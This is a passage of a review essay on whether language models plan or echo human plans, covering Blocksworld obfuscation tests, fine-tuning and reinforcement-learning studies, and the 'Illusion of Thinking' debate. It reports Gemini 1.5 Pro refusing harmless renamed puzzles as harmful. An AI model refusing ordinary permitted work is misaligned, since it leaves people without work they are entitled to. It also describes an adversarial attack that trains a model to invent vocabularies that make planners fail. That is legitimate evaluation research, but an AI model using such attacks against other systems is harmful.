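The results in the first row can't come from verbatim copying, because all of these problems were new to the model. But what the model had learned was specific to particular domains and lengths. In Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 98.5% to 13.5% on the longer problems. In a domain about making sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, it handled the allergies correctly but often left some children out when there were more children than usual.

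Huang and colleagues tested whether the model could plan but was unused to writing such long answers. They supplied the first 15 correct actions of each long plan, so that the rest was of a familiar length. The best version of the model then completed 54.2% of the plans, a big improvement but far below its results on short problems.

In the new domains, the share of legal plans rose from 20.1% to 75.5% when the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences in the training prompts. When they also trained the model to write down each action's preconditions and effects, the share rose to 100%. But the share of valid plans stayed at zero. The model could work out what an action would do in an unfamiliar domain, but it could not choose actions that would reach the goal.

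### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found the same pattern with a smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen-3 1.7B on 40,000 examples from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, keeping a fifth for validation. Each example contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, followed by a plan. A classical planner, not people, wrote the plans, and VAL checked them.

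After three passes through the data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 held-out problems from the same ten domains. It solved every problem in two of them but only 16% in Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space. It solved none of 500 problems from two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans for these used the notation correctly and seldom broke a rule, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The prompt stated the rules of both domains, so a system that works out plans from rules would have had all the information it needed.

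Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants to find out what the model depended on.

| Version | Valid plans, ten familiar domains | Valid plans, two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Compact format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Reward from a validator | 78.1% | 0% |

For the first variant, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts with labels such as "a_0" and "o_7". They used new labels for each problem, in both training and testing. They treat the 11.5-point drop in success as a sign that the model relied on the meanings of words. But most of the drop comes from a single domain, Maintenance, where success fell from 98% to zero. In the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and in Blocksworld, success rose from 90% to 100%.

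So most of what the model had learned didn't depend on the names, but it still couldn't use any of it in a new domain. It may have learned to recognise each of the ten sets of rules by its structure and apply a separate routine to each. If so, a model can cope with renaming without being able to plan from unfamiliar rules.

For the second variant, the researchers removed the time stamps, brackets and end marker from the plans without changing any actions. The Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%, while scores in four other domains improved. Brackets don't affect which plan is valid, so the drop would be strong evidence of imitation if it held up over repeated runs, but the researchers ran each version only once. The original model's Blocksworld score was 96% after the first pass through the data, 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The 4% could therefore partly reflect when training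 stopped.

The zeros in the new domains are more reliable, because 500 failures in a row can't be bad luck with particular problems. But there were only two new domains, and the model was tiny by current standards. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that ten training domains may be too few for a model to learn what planning problems have in common. Huang and colleagues' model was four times as large and also solved nothing in its two new domains, but it was trained on only eight domains. We can't tell from either result how a far larger model would do if it were trained on a far wider range of problems.

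### Rewarding plans that work

Fine-tuning gave these models one reference plan per problem to imitate, although many other plans may be just as good. Reinforcement learning with a validator can reward any of them.

Huang and colleagues further trained their fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on a small set of long problems. Its success rate rose from 34.8% to 41.5% on other long problems, and from zero to 12.5% in the two new domains, or about 50 of 400 problems. This was the best transfer to new domains in these studies. On the long problems, ordinary fine-tuning with the same extra data helped less.

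Even so, the reward gave invalid plans partial credit for the longest unbroken run of actions they shared with a reference plan, so the model was still partly learning to resemble an example. The transfer was fragile too. When the researchers gave the same training to a version that had learned to mark and correct its mistakes, that version solved no problems in the new domains. A version with no reinforcement learning, which restated the goal and counted the remaining steps before each action, solved 5.5% of the problems there.

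Belcamino and colleagues' third variant used VAL to set the reward. The model wrote three plans for each problem and received 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal one that missed the goal, and −0.1 for one that broke a rule. They started from the compact-format model after one pass, when it solved 51.9% of the familiar problems, because an untrained model would have written too few valid plans to learn from. After half a pass of reinforcement learning, it solved 80.1%. At the end it scored 92% in Blocksworld, compared with 4% for imitation in the same format, but only 14% in Parking, compared with 62% for imitation. It still solved no problems in the new domains.

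This kind of training might create an ability to plan, or it might only make a model choose better among plans it could already write. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind *ALPINE*, addresses this question with a proof and some small experiments. The proof covers the most common method, policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for anything else. It shows that each update is then equivalent to fine-tuning on the correct paths that the model has just written.

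A single update therefore only selects among paths the model has already written. But the updated model writes a new batch of paths, including some it would hardly ever have written before, and the next update reinforces the correct ones. Over many rounds, the model can get well beyond its original examples. On a network of 100 nodes, reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on new pairs of start and goal nodes, while more fine-tuning on the original examples reduced it.

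Training made the model's paths less varied: it became more likely to write the paths it already wrote most often, until it wrote only one for each pair. By then, its accuracy on new pairs was falling. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which preserves variety but limits how much the model can improve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when they had a great many attempts. This points towards selection, because we would expect it if training had mostly made good answers more likely and reduced the variety of answers. The study didn't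 test planning, and the result may depend on how long and how widely a model explores during training.

Another method of reinforcement learning, Q-learning, can teach a model to join journeys together. It values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the best step that could follow:

Q(current, next) ← reward + max Q(next, any following node).

Suppose the model earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for a step between unconnected nodes. In the five-station example, it first learns that going from 4 to 5 is worth 1. Going from 3 to 4 then becomes valuable because it makes that step possible, followed by going from 2 to 3 and then from 1 to 2. The value spreads back from the goal along the whole route, even though no training example covered all of it.

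Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough exploration, the scores of a model trained with Q-learning reflect all the true links and reachable pairs. When they rewarded only a complete correct path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The proof also requires the model to keep trying every combination of goal, current node and next node. For 100 nodes there are a manageable million combinations, but for several hundred blocks the number of arrangements alone is astronomical. The model also still learns a map of only one network, which doesn't help it plan in another.

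Because policy gradient is equivalent to fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers probably wouldn't be enough to teach a model the path-star task if it had to answer at once. A model that guesses will find the right arm one time in five, and the update will then teach it to imitate those answers, which is the same training that failed before. If the model could write some working first, the reward would favour working that led to the right arm, such as tracing the path back from the goal. Developers train reasoning models in roughly this way, which may be why those models improved so much more than the small ones in these experiments.

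### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also start with a trained model's answer and ask which training documents shaped it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) did this for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted more in training. They applied these to 2.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' training text and compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

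For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For mathematical questions, the influential documents seldom contained the answer. A document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type, and many of these documents showed a method in formulas or code.

This is evidence against models looking up such answers, though the answers could have been in training text outside the sample. It doesn't rule out echoing, because a model can echo a method as well as an answer. It can carefully apply a method from a tutorial, or follow the method's surface pattern and get the right answer on easy cases. We can't tell which it did from influence scores alone.

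Ruis and colleagues didn't trace any plans, but their method would suit Blocksworld well. If a model had learned the procedure of clearing the table and rebuilding, documents that explain the procedure should influence its plans for many different instances. Each plan should instead depend on pages with a very similar solution if the model was recalling particular plans. The comparison could point to recall for the Sussman anomaly, whose solution has been printed many times, and to procedure for a random arrangement of ten blocks. Only someone with access to a model's training text could run this comparison, which for GPT-5 means OpenAI.

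## Can models plan when familiar words are replaced?

Testers can remove the words a model learned to expect from its training, even if they can't see the training text. They do this by obfuscation, which replaces the names in a problem but keeps the rules the same.

The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues included in PlanBench. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb" and stacking becomes "overcome". The facts get new names too. A block with nothing on it is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The block in the hand is in "pain", and a block on top of another one "craves" it. In one instance B starts on C, and the goal is to have C on B:

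| | Ordinary words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Pick up x: legal when x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | Attack x: legal when province x, planet x, harmony |
| The plan | Unstack B from C, put down B, pick up C, stack C on B | Feast B from C, succumb B, attack C, overcome C from B |

A classical planner does the same work on both versions, because it only ever checks whether two names match. Let f be the renaming, which gives each old name a new one of its own. The earlier rule for how an action a turns a state s into s′ then becomes

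f(s′) = (f(s) \ f(del(a))) ∪ f(add(a)).

Renaming an action doesn't change when it can be used or what it does. Every valid plan for one version is therefore valid for the other once you swap the names, and the planner has the same number of states to search.

A system that echoes human plans should do much worse when the words are replaced. In ordinary text, people who pick up a block then stack it or put it down, so a model can write a plausible plan by following familiar word patterns. Such patterns are little help with the renamed actions, because "attack" usually appears with armies and enemies, and "succumb" rarely follows "feast". It seems that a model has to use the rules in the prompt to solve the renamed problem.

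### From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3 on 600 PlanBench problems, first with ordinary names and then with the names replaced. They gave both models the full rules and a solved example in the new vocabulary. GPT-4 solved 206 problems with the ordinary names, 26 (4.3%) with misleading words, and 12 (2%) with random strings of letters and digits. InstructGPT-3 solved 41, 14 and 6, respectively.

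For more than a year, new models got better at the ordinary problems but hardly any better at the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten conventional language models from four companies. Without a solved example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 ordinary problems and 5 renamed ones, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 ordinary problems and no renamed ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on Mystery Blocksworld because it refused to answer, on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Presumably the words "attack" and "pain" set off a safety filter, an extreme case of a model reacting to the vocabulary instead of the problem.

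To check whether GPT-4 simply hadn't realised what the words stood for, the researchers added a complete key to the prompt, with entries such as "attack" for picking a block up from the table. They invited GPT-4 to think in terms of blocks and translate its answer back at the end. It solved 10% of the problems, still far below its 34% with ordinary words. Language models are good at translating, and GPT-4 could solve a third of these problems in plain English, so it had both of the skills it needed but mostly failed to combine them.

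### o1-preview

The results changed in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on ordinary, renamed, longer and unsolvable problems.

| Blocksworld problems | Correct answers from o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary words, 3 to 5 blocks | 587 of 600 (97.8%) |
| Misleading words, 3 to 5 blocks | 317 of 600 (52.8%) |
| Random strings, 3 to 5 blocks | 224 of 600 (37.3%) |
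| Ordinary words, 6 to 20 blocks | 26 of 110 (23.6%) |
| Ordinary words, no solution exists | 27 of 100 |
| Random strings, no solution exists | 16 of 100 |

The misleading words had been public for two years by then, so o1-preview might have trained on them. The researchers therefore made up new random strings, in which picking up a block became "u64y1a9apusmslxb". Nobody could have published plans in that vocabulary, yet o1-preview solved 224 of the problems. (They also changed the format of the prompt, so the gap between 317 and 224 may not be entirely due to the names.)

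The study also compared results on Mystery Blocksworld with and without a solved example in the prompt, which would give an echoing system something to copy. GPT-4 did better with the example, solving 26 problems, up from 1 without it, but o1-preview did worse, solving 247, down from 317. So o1-preview didn't depend on having a similar plan in the prompt.

Renaming still cut o1-preview's success rate by nearly half, and longer problems cut it even more. The 110 longer problems each needed at least 20 actions, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers suspected that the length of its reasoning was limited.

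Each unsolvable problem had one impossible requirement added to its goal, such as having C on D when the goal already had D on C. With ordinary words, o1-preview correctly said that no plan existed in 27 cases, returned an empty plan in 19, and gave a complete but useless plan in the other 54. Earlier models had generally failed to identify unsolvable problems. With random strings, o1-preview did worse, and it also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary words.

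In one case, o1-preview's justification for a wrong plan was that it had put A on C, because A was on B and B was on C. People do use "on top of" that way, but the rules in the prompt don't. The answer followed the everyday meaning of the phrase instead of the prompt's definition, an error that renaming is supposed to prevent.

At the prices of the time, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, and the researchers spent $1,897.55 on o1 in less than a week. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems in each of the three small sets, taking about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per problem with ordinary words and 111 seconds with random strings.

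Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had described earlier models as approximate retrievers. They wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner instead, but they thought its gains were neither general nor robust.

### Eight domains in random strings

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder version of the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, using the competition's range of sizes. Two of the domains were Blocksworld and Sokoban. The other six involved delivering packages (Transport), operating a lift (Miconic), collecting samples and sending back data with planetary rovers (Rovers), painting a floor in a pattern with robots (Floortile), making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), and collecting spanners and tightening nuts at a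 gate (Spanner).

Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The lack of tools matters because a model that could run code might write a search program to do the planning. VAL checked every plan. Any valid plan counted, however long, so the study doesn't test whether models can find the shortest one.

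For the second half of the study, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

| | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
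| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | none |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 | none |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 | none |

When every name was scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer problems than the best classical planner and more than the other two planners. GPT-4 had solved only 2% of far smaller scrambled problems. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested in 2023 that success on renamed problems would show that a model can plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro meets that standard.

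Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems in total when random strings replaced the ordinary names, and it's hard to say how much of that drop the renaming caused. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner problems with ordinary names and 41 with random strings. Unless the ordinary names somehow misled it, that gain shows how much results can vary when each model gets one attempt per problem. Still, every model that solved anything did worse overall with random strings, so the loss is probably real. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems, so familiar names evidently reduce the work it has to do, even if it can mostly manage without them.

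The classical planners still need far fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips to run.

### Sokoban without the word "Sokoban"

Gemini models show their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found from it that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the domain even though every name was a random string. For example, it could tell from the structure of the rules that a problem about moving things around a grid was Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

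A model that recognises Blocksworld behind the random strings can translate them back into blocks and hands, then use anything it has read about stacking blocks, such as the advice to clear the table first. So in these four domains, success with random strings is little better evidence of planning than success with ordinary names.

The other four domains are therefore the relevant test. If recognition explained Gemini's good results, its performance should have dropped much more where it recognised nothing.

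| Domain | Ordinary names (of 45) | Random strings (of 45) | Best classical planner overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recognised* | | | |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| *Not recognised* | | | |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |

When the familiar words were replaced, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. It could hardly have solved those 134 problems by following familiar words, because there weren't any and it never named a familiar domain in its reasoning. It probably worked from the rules in the prompt. This is the best evidence in the study that a language model can work out a plan from what the actions require and change.

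These results leave some room to doubt that Gemini was planning. It may have recognised more than it wrote down. All eight domains come from a public competition, so it could have trained on problems with the same structure without learning to name them. Also, 84 of the 134 successes come from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same short pattern of actions repeats many times. In Childsnack, a model that works out how to make and serve one sandwich can mostly repeat the steps for the next child. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, Gemini solved about half as many problems as the classical planner, with or without the familiar words.

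Unlike Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost proportionally far more in the four domains that Gemini recognised than in the other four. GPT-5 dropped from 73 to 43 in the recognised domains and from 132 to 109 in the others, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 50 to 12 and from 107 to 81. The recognised domains include Blocksworld and Sokoban, two of the most written-about puzzles in the field. Perhaps familiar names helped GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 most in the domains they had the most to remember about, or perhaps those domains need more careful reasoning, which leaves less capacity for decoding strings. Either way, Gemini's small losses there may be partly due to recognising the domains despite the replaced words. Its small losses in the other four are harder to explain this way.

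### Forty small problems

In a later study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that Qwen 2.5-72B's success in Blocksworld fell from 67.5% to 40% as they replaced more and more of the names. They used only 40 small problems, with at most eight blocks each. Their result does not contradict the findings above, because Qwen 2.5-72B is a conventional language model, which Alibaba released in 2024. It should be compared with GPT-4.1 in Corrêa and colleagues' study, which fell from 20 solved problems to none, rather than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

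Most obfuscation tests replace all the names at once, but Debnath and colleagues replaced a quarter of the action and fact names at a time. They used the same 40 problems throughout, so the rules and the length of the shortest plan stayed the same.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

The success rate declines gradually, as if each familiar word helped a little. If the model had relied on recognising the whole problem, we might have expected a sudden drop once the problem no longer looked like Blocksworld. With 40 problems, we can't be sure of the shape of the decline. The plausible ranges for the true success rate are wide, from 52% to 80% with ordinary names and from 26% to 55% with none of them.

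Debnath and colleagues also made the test harder by asking for only the final list of actions and limiting the answer to 2,048 tokens, so the model had little chance to work anything out in writing. A plan failed if it contained an illegal move, but also if the model miscopied one of the meaningless names, which is not a planning mistake.

A result in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with the main one. On two other sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30% of those with ordinary names and 35% of those with uninformative ones. The two sets contained different problems, so this isn't a direct test of renaming, and the researchers say they can't explain the pattern. Still, it's a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the 27.5-point drop.

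### The choice of words

So far, "renamed" has meant replacing familiar words with either random strings, which mean nothing, or words like "attack", which mean something else. Which kind is harder depends on the model and on the words.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model from Alibaba, on the same 300 four-block problems in 15 different vocabularies. QwQ solved 96% of the problems with ordinary words, but only 5% to 47% with the new vocabularies.

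Replacement words hurt planning most when they fit a different coherent story, such as gardening or legal proceedings, or included natural opposites like "plant" and "harvest". Abstract philosophical terms and unrelated words did less harm. This makes sense if the model keeps falling back on the words' usual meanings, because "plant" and "harvest" suggest the wrong sequence of events, while unrelated words don't suggest any particular next step.

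When one vocabulary replaced the familiar words with random strings, QwQ identified the problem as Blocksworld, translated the strings, and solved it in about 2,000 tokens. Its successful attempts with misleading words took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in QwQ's training text. They saw no sign that it recognized the problem in the other vocabularies.

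In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent names that make another model's plans fail. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. DeepSeek-R1's success rate in Blocksworld fell from 89% with ordinary names to 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 92%, 44% and 40%. On an even simpler task, in which a character in a small grid has to fetch a key and unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83% to 14%.

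These numbers come from a deliberate search for the worst case, and most people who write planning problems aren't trying to sabotage them. But they limit what we can conclude from Gemini's 231. Corrêa and colleagues call random strings highly adversarial for language models, but the strings were harder than misleading words only for GPT-4 and o1-preview, and easier for QwQ. Corrêa and colleagues didn't try misleading words on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in any of these experiments. Obadinma and Zhu published later but attacked only older models. We therefore can't tell from either study how Gemini 3.1 Pro, or any model released since, would cope with a vocabulary designed to confuse it.

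### Failing to read or failing to plan?

To solve a renamed problem, a model has to keep track of what the new names refer to and also find the right actions. We can't tell from a wrong answer which of these the model failed to do. The same is true when people stumble over unfamiliar wording.

Obadinma and Zhu tried to separate interpreting the new names from planning. They showed DeepSeek-R1 the renamed rules and asked it only to guess what each name originally meant. It got most of them right, even for vocabularies in which its plans had failed. When they rewrote the problems using its guesses, it solved most of them. The clearest results came from a simple task of walking to an object, but the results were similar in Blocksworld, where the guesses were a bit less accurate. So DeepSeek-R1 could interpret the names and could plan, as long as it did one at a time. GPT-4 had the same difficulty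 more severely, solving only 10% of the problems even with the full key.

Another of their results suggests that much of the difficulty lies in reading the problem. In one method they tested, the language model writes the problem as code and a formal solver finds the plan. DeepSeek-R1 solved 98% of the key-and-door problems this way with ordinary names, but only 3% with the attacker's names. Names don't affect how well a solver works, so the mistakes must have come from the code the model wrote.

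Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ's internal activity each time it wrote an action name while working on a renamed problem. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, its representation of "attack", which stood for "pick up", became more like its representations of the words that meant "pick up" in other vocabularies. In effect, the model was learning the word's new meaning. When the researchers inserted these later representations near the start of new attempts, the success rate rose from 33% to as much as 43%. Some of QwQ's failures therefore came from not having learned the new meanings well enough or early enough.

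A low score on renamed problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan. It's much better evidence that the plans it writes in ordinary language depend on familiar wording. That weakness would matter to a company whose warehouse software calls its lorries "R7" and its loading bays "Q", even if the model fails because it misreads the renamed problems.

It also partly weakens the original argument against GPT-4. GPT-4 could have scored 2% because it was able to plan but couldn't apply that ability to strange words. But it solved only a third of the ordinary problems and still did poorly on the reworded ones when given the key, so there was little sign that it could plan in either case.

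### Recognition is not a solution

Success on a renamed problem is ambiguous too, because the model might have recognised a familiar kind of problem behind the new words. Corrêa and colleagues used new problems, so Gemini couldn't have looked up the answers, and knowing that a problem is Sokoban doesn't tell you where to push the boxes. But recognition can supply a method and a familiar way to think about the objects. That is nearly all a model needs in Blocksworld, where unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding always works. It helps much less in Sokoban, where Gemini solved only about a third of the problems.

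Renaming therefore exposes a model that echoes by going from one familiar phrase to the next, which is roughly the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati suggested in 2023. But a model can still pass if it echoes by identifying the type of problem and applying a stored routine. Belcamino and colleagues' small model may have been doing this, since it coped with new names but not with new domains.

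A tester could catch the second kind by changing a rule as well as the names. Suppose the tester scrambles the names in Blocksworld and also limits the table to three places for blocks. The other rules stay the same, so a model would probably still recognise the domain. But if it then tried to put every block on the table, its plan would become illegal at the fourth block. A model that worked from the stated rules would move blocks between the three towers instead, and a classical planner would find such a plan without any change to its program.

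## Where does models' planning fail, and do the failures look like imitation?

A model that plans and one that echoes human plans can give the same right answer, but they should make different mistakes. If a model tried to put a fourth block on a table with room for only three, the mistake would suggest imitation, because the plan would have worked under the usual rules.

A model that echoes human plans should revert to the plan for the familiar version of a problem, even when the new version is no harder. A model that can plan, but only to a limited extent, should do about equally well on both versions and fail when a problem needs more steps or memory than it has available. So the best tests vary either familiarity or difficulty while holding the other constant.

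### The wolf eats the cabbage

In an old puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. He has to take the goat first and bring it back once, and the solution takes seven crossings.

Now suppose the goat doesn't eat cabbage, but the wolf eats both cabbages and goats. The puzzle is as hard as before, and the solution is the same except that the wolf and the goat swap roles. A limited planner that could solve the original could solve this one too. A model echoing the original solution would take the goat first, leaving the wolf to eat the cabbage.

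That answer would be good evidence of imitation, but it wouldn't prove that the model can't plan. People who know a riddle well also answer it before hearing the end. A tester could check that the model had taken in the new rules by asking it to repeat them, and then see whether it still sent the goat.

Some older models produced plans with a familiar structure but the wrong details. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) compared language models' plans with those of a classical planner. In one Blocksworld problem, B was on C, and the planner began by unstacking B. Alibaba's Qwen-Coder began by unstacking A from C, although A wasn't there. If you swap A and B throughout Qwen-Coder's plan, it contains all six of the planner's actions in the right order, plus two extra actions that take C off the block it has just been stacked on and put it back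 on the table. The model may have mixed up A and B, but it also undid part of the goal right after achieving it.

Across the whole study, 21.9% of the models' plans were valid. On average, only the first 2.65 actions could be executed, while the planner's solutions averaged 8.4 actions. A model that could plan but ran short of memory should usually get further than that.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

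Researchers at Apple made puzzles bigger instead of changing their rules. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle:

- the Tower of Hanoi, in which n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over each other
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too
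- Blocks World, their name for restacking blocks

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that don't reason before answering. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked the moves with a simulator. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions, or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although plenty of tokens remained. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

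We would expect a limited planner to collapse as puzzles get bigger, but we would expect the same of a model that echoes human plans, because bigger puzzles are also less familiar. Textbooks often print the seven moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, but hardly anyone prints the 255 moves for eight.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse resulted mostly from how Apple designed the tests. (He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of his objections is that the answers become too long. At about ten tokens per move, listing the solution for n discs takes roughly 10(2^n − 1) tokens, or about 41,000 for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit.

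However, most models collapsed before nine discs, and a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. Someone who repeated the test had posted an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper drops the sizes above 12 discs and responds that, with eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Because these attempts failed on a wrong move, neither the token limit nor a choice to stop early explains most of the collapse.

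Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple's scoring counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined Hanoi and River Crossing, makes the same criticism. Lawsen says the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no examples of a model doing so.

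The impossible puzzles could have been the most informative in the study. They closely resemble solvable puzzles, so a model that was echoing human plans would probably have written out a confident series of crossings, much as o1-preview often wrote out plans for impossible block problems. A model that was good at planning would have reported that there was no solution. The scoring counted both answers as failures, so the scores don't show which one the models gave.

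### Following a procedure and finding a plan

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. He thinks this shows the models understood the solution and failed only at writing it out.

The programs in Lawsen's test show that the models could state a correct method, which answers the charge that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. But the Hanoi program is a standard exercise for beginners, and a model could reproduce it from memory, so the test doesn't rule out that the models were echoing.

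The Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any planning once you know the rule, because you never have to compare possible futures. Every other move takes the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models an explicit algorithm didn't help them. A model that has the algorithm doesn't need to find a plan, so its remaining failures must come from carrying out the algorithm.

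Small slips are enough to produce a collapse like this. A model that made an average of one random mistake per thousand tokens would complete the eight-disc puzzle only 8% of the time, rising to 77% with one mistake per ten thousand. A person could also easily slip while writing out 255 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't plan.

Other puzzles have short solutions but require difficult choices. Lawsen uses this to explain why models could make over a hundred correct moves in Hanoi but struggled with puzzles that take fewer moves. But Hanoi is also one of the most famous puzzles, so familiarity could explain the same difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an obscure puzzle with easy choices or a famous one with hard choices. Lawsen also points out that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the checker accepted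 any valid solution, so the models may have been attempting a harder problem than necessary.

### How close do plans come to the shortest?

The length of a valid plan can give some evidence of how a model found it. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 174 Blocksworld problems to Gemini 3 Pro, the company's own model. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL, one solved example, and the facts about the starting position in scrambled order.

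| What made the problems harder | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, each with one needed block | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, number of towers and number of needed blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| More towers, each with two needed blocks | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini failed on about two-thirds of the problems, but 43 of its 61 valid plans were as short as possible. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the second and fourth sets, but the counts in its appendix come to 33% and 36%. The main text also describes the valid plans in the second set as always optimal, although the appendix lists one with 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

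These plans did not come from the crude procedure of putting every block on the table first. In the easiest problem of the third set, 50 blocks stand in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks above it and block 16 has three. Gemini moved those ten blocks to the table and then stacked block 3 on block 16, which took 22 actions. Putting every block on the table first would have taken 90.

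But finding the shortest plan doesn't require search in the first three sets. The researchers deliberately placed the needed blocks so that a simple formula gives the minimum. If g is the number of needed blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks above block b, the shortest plan has

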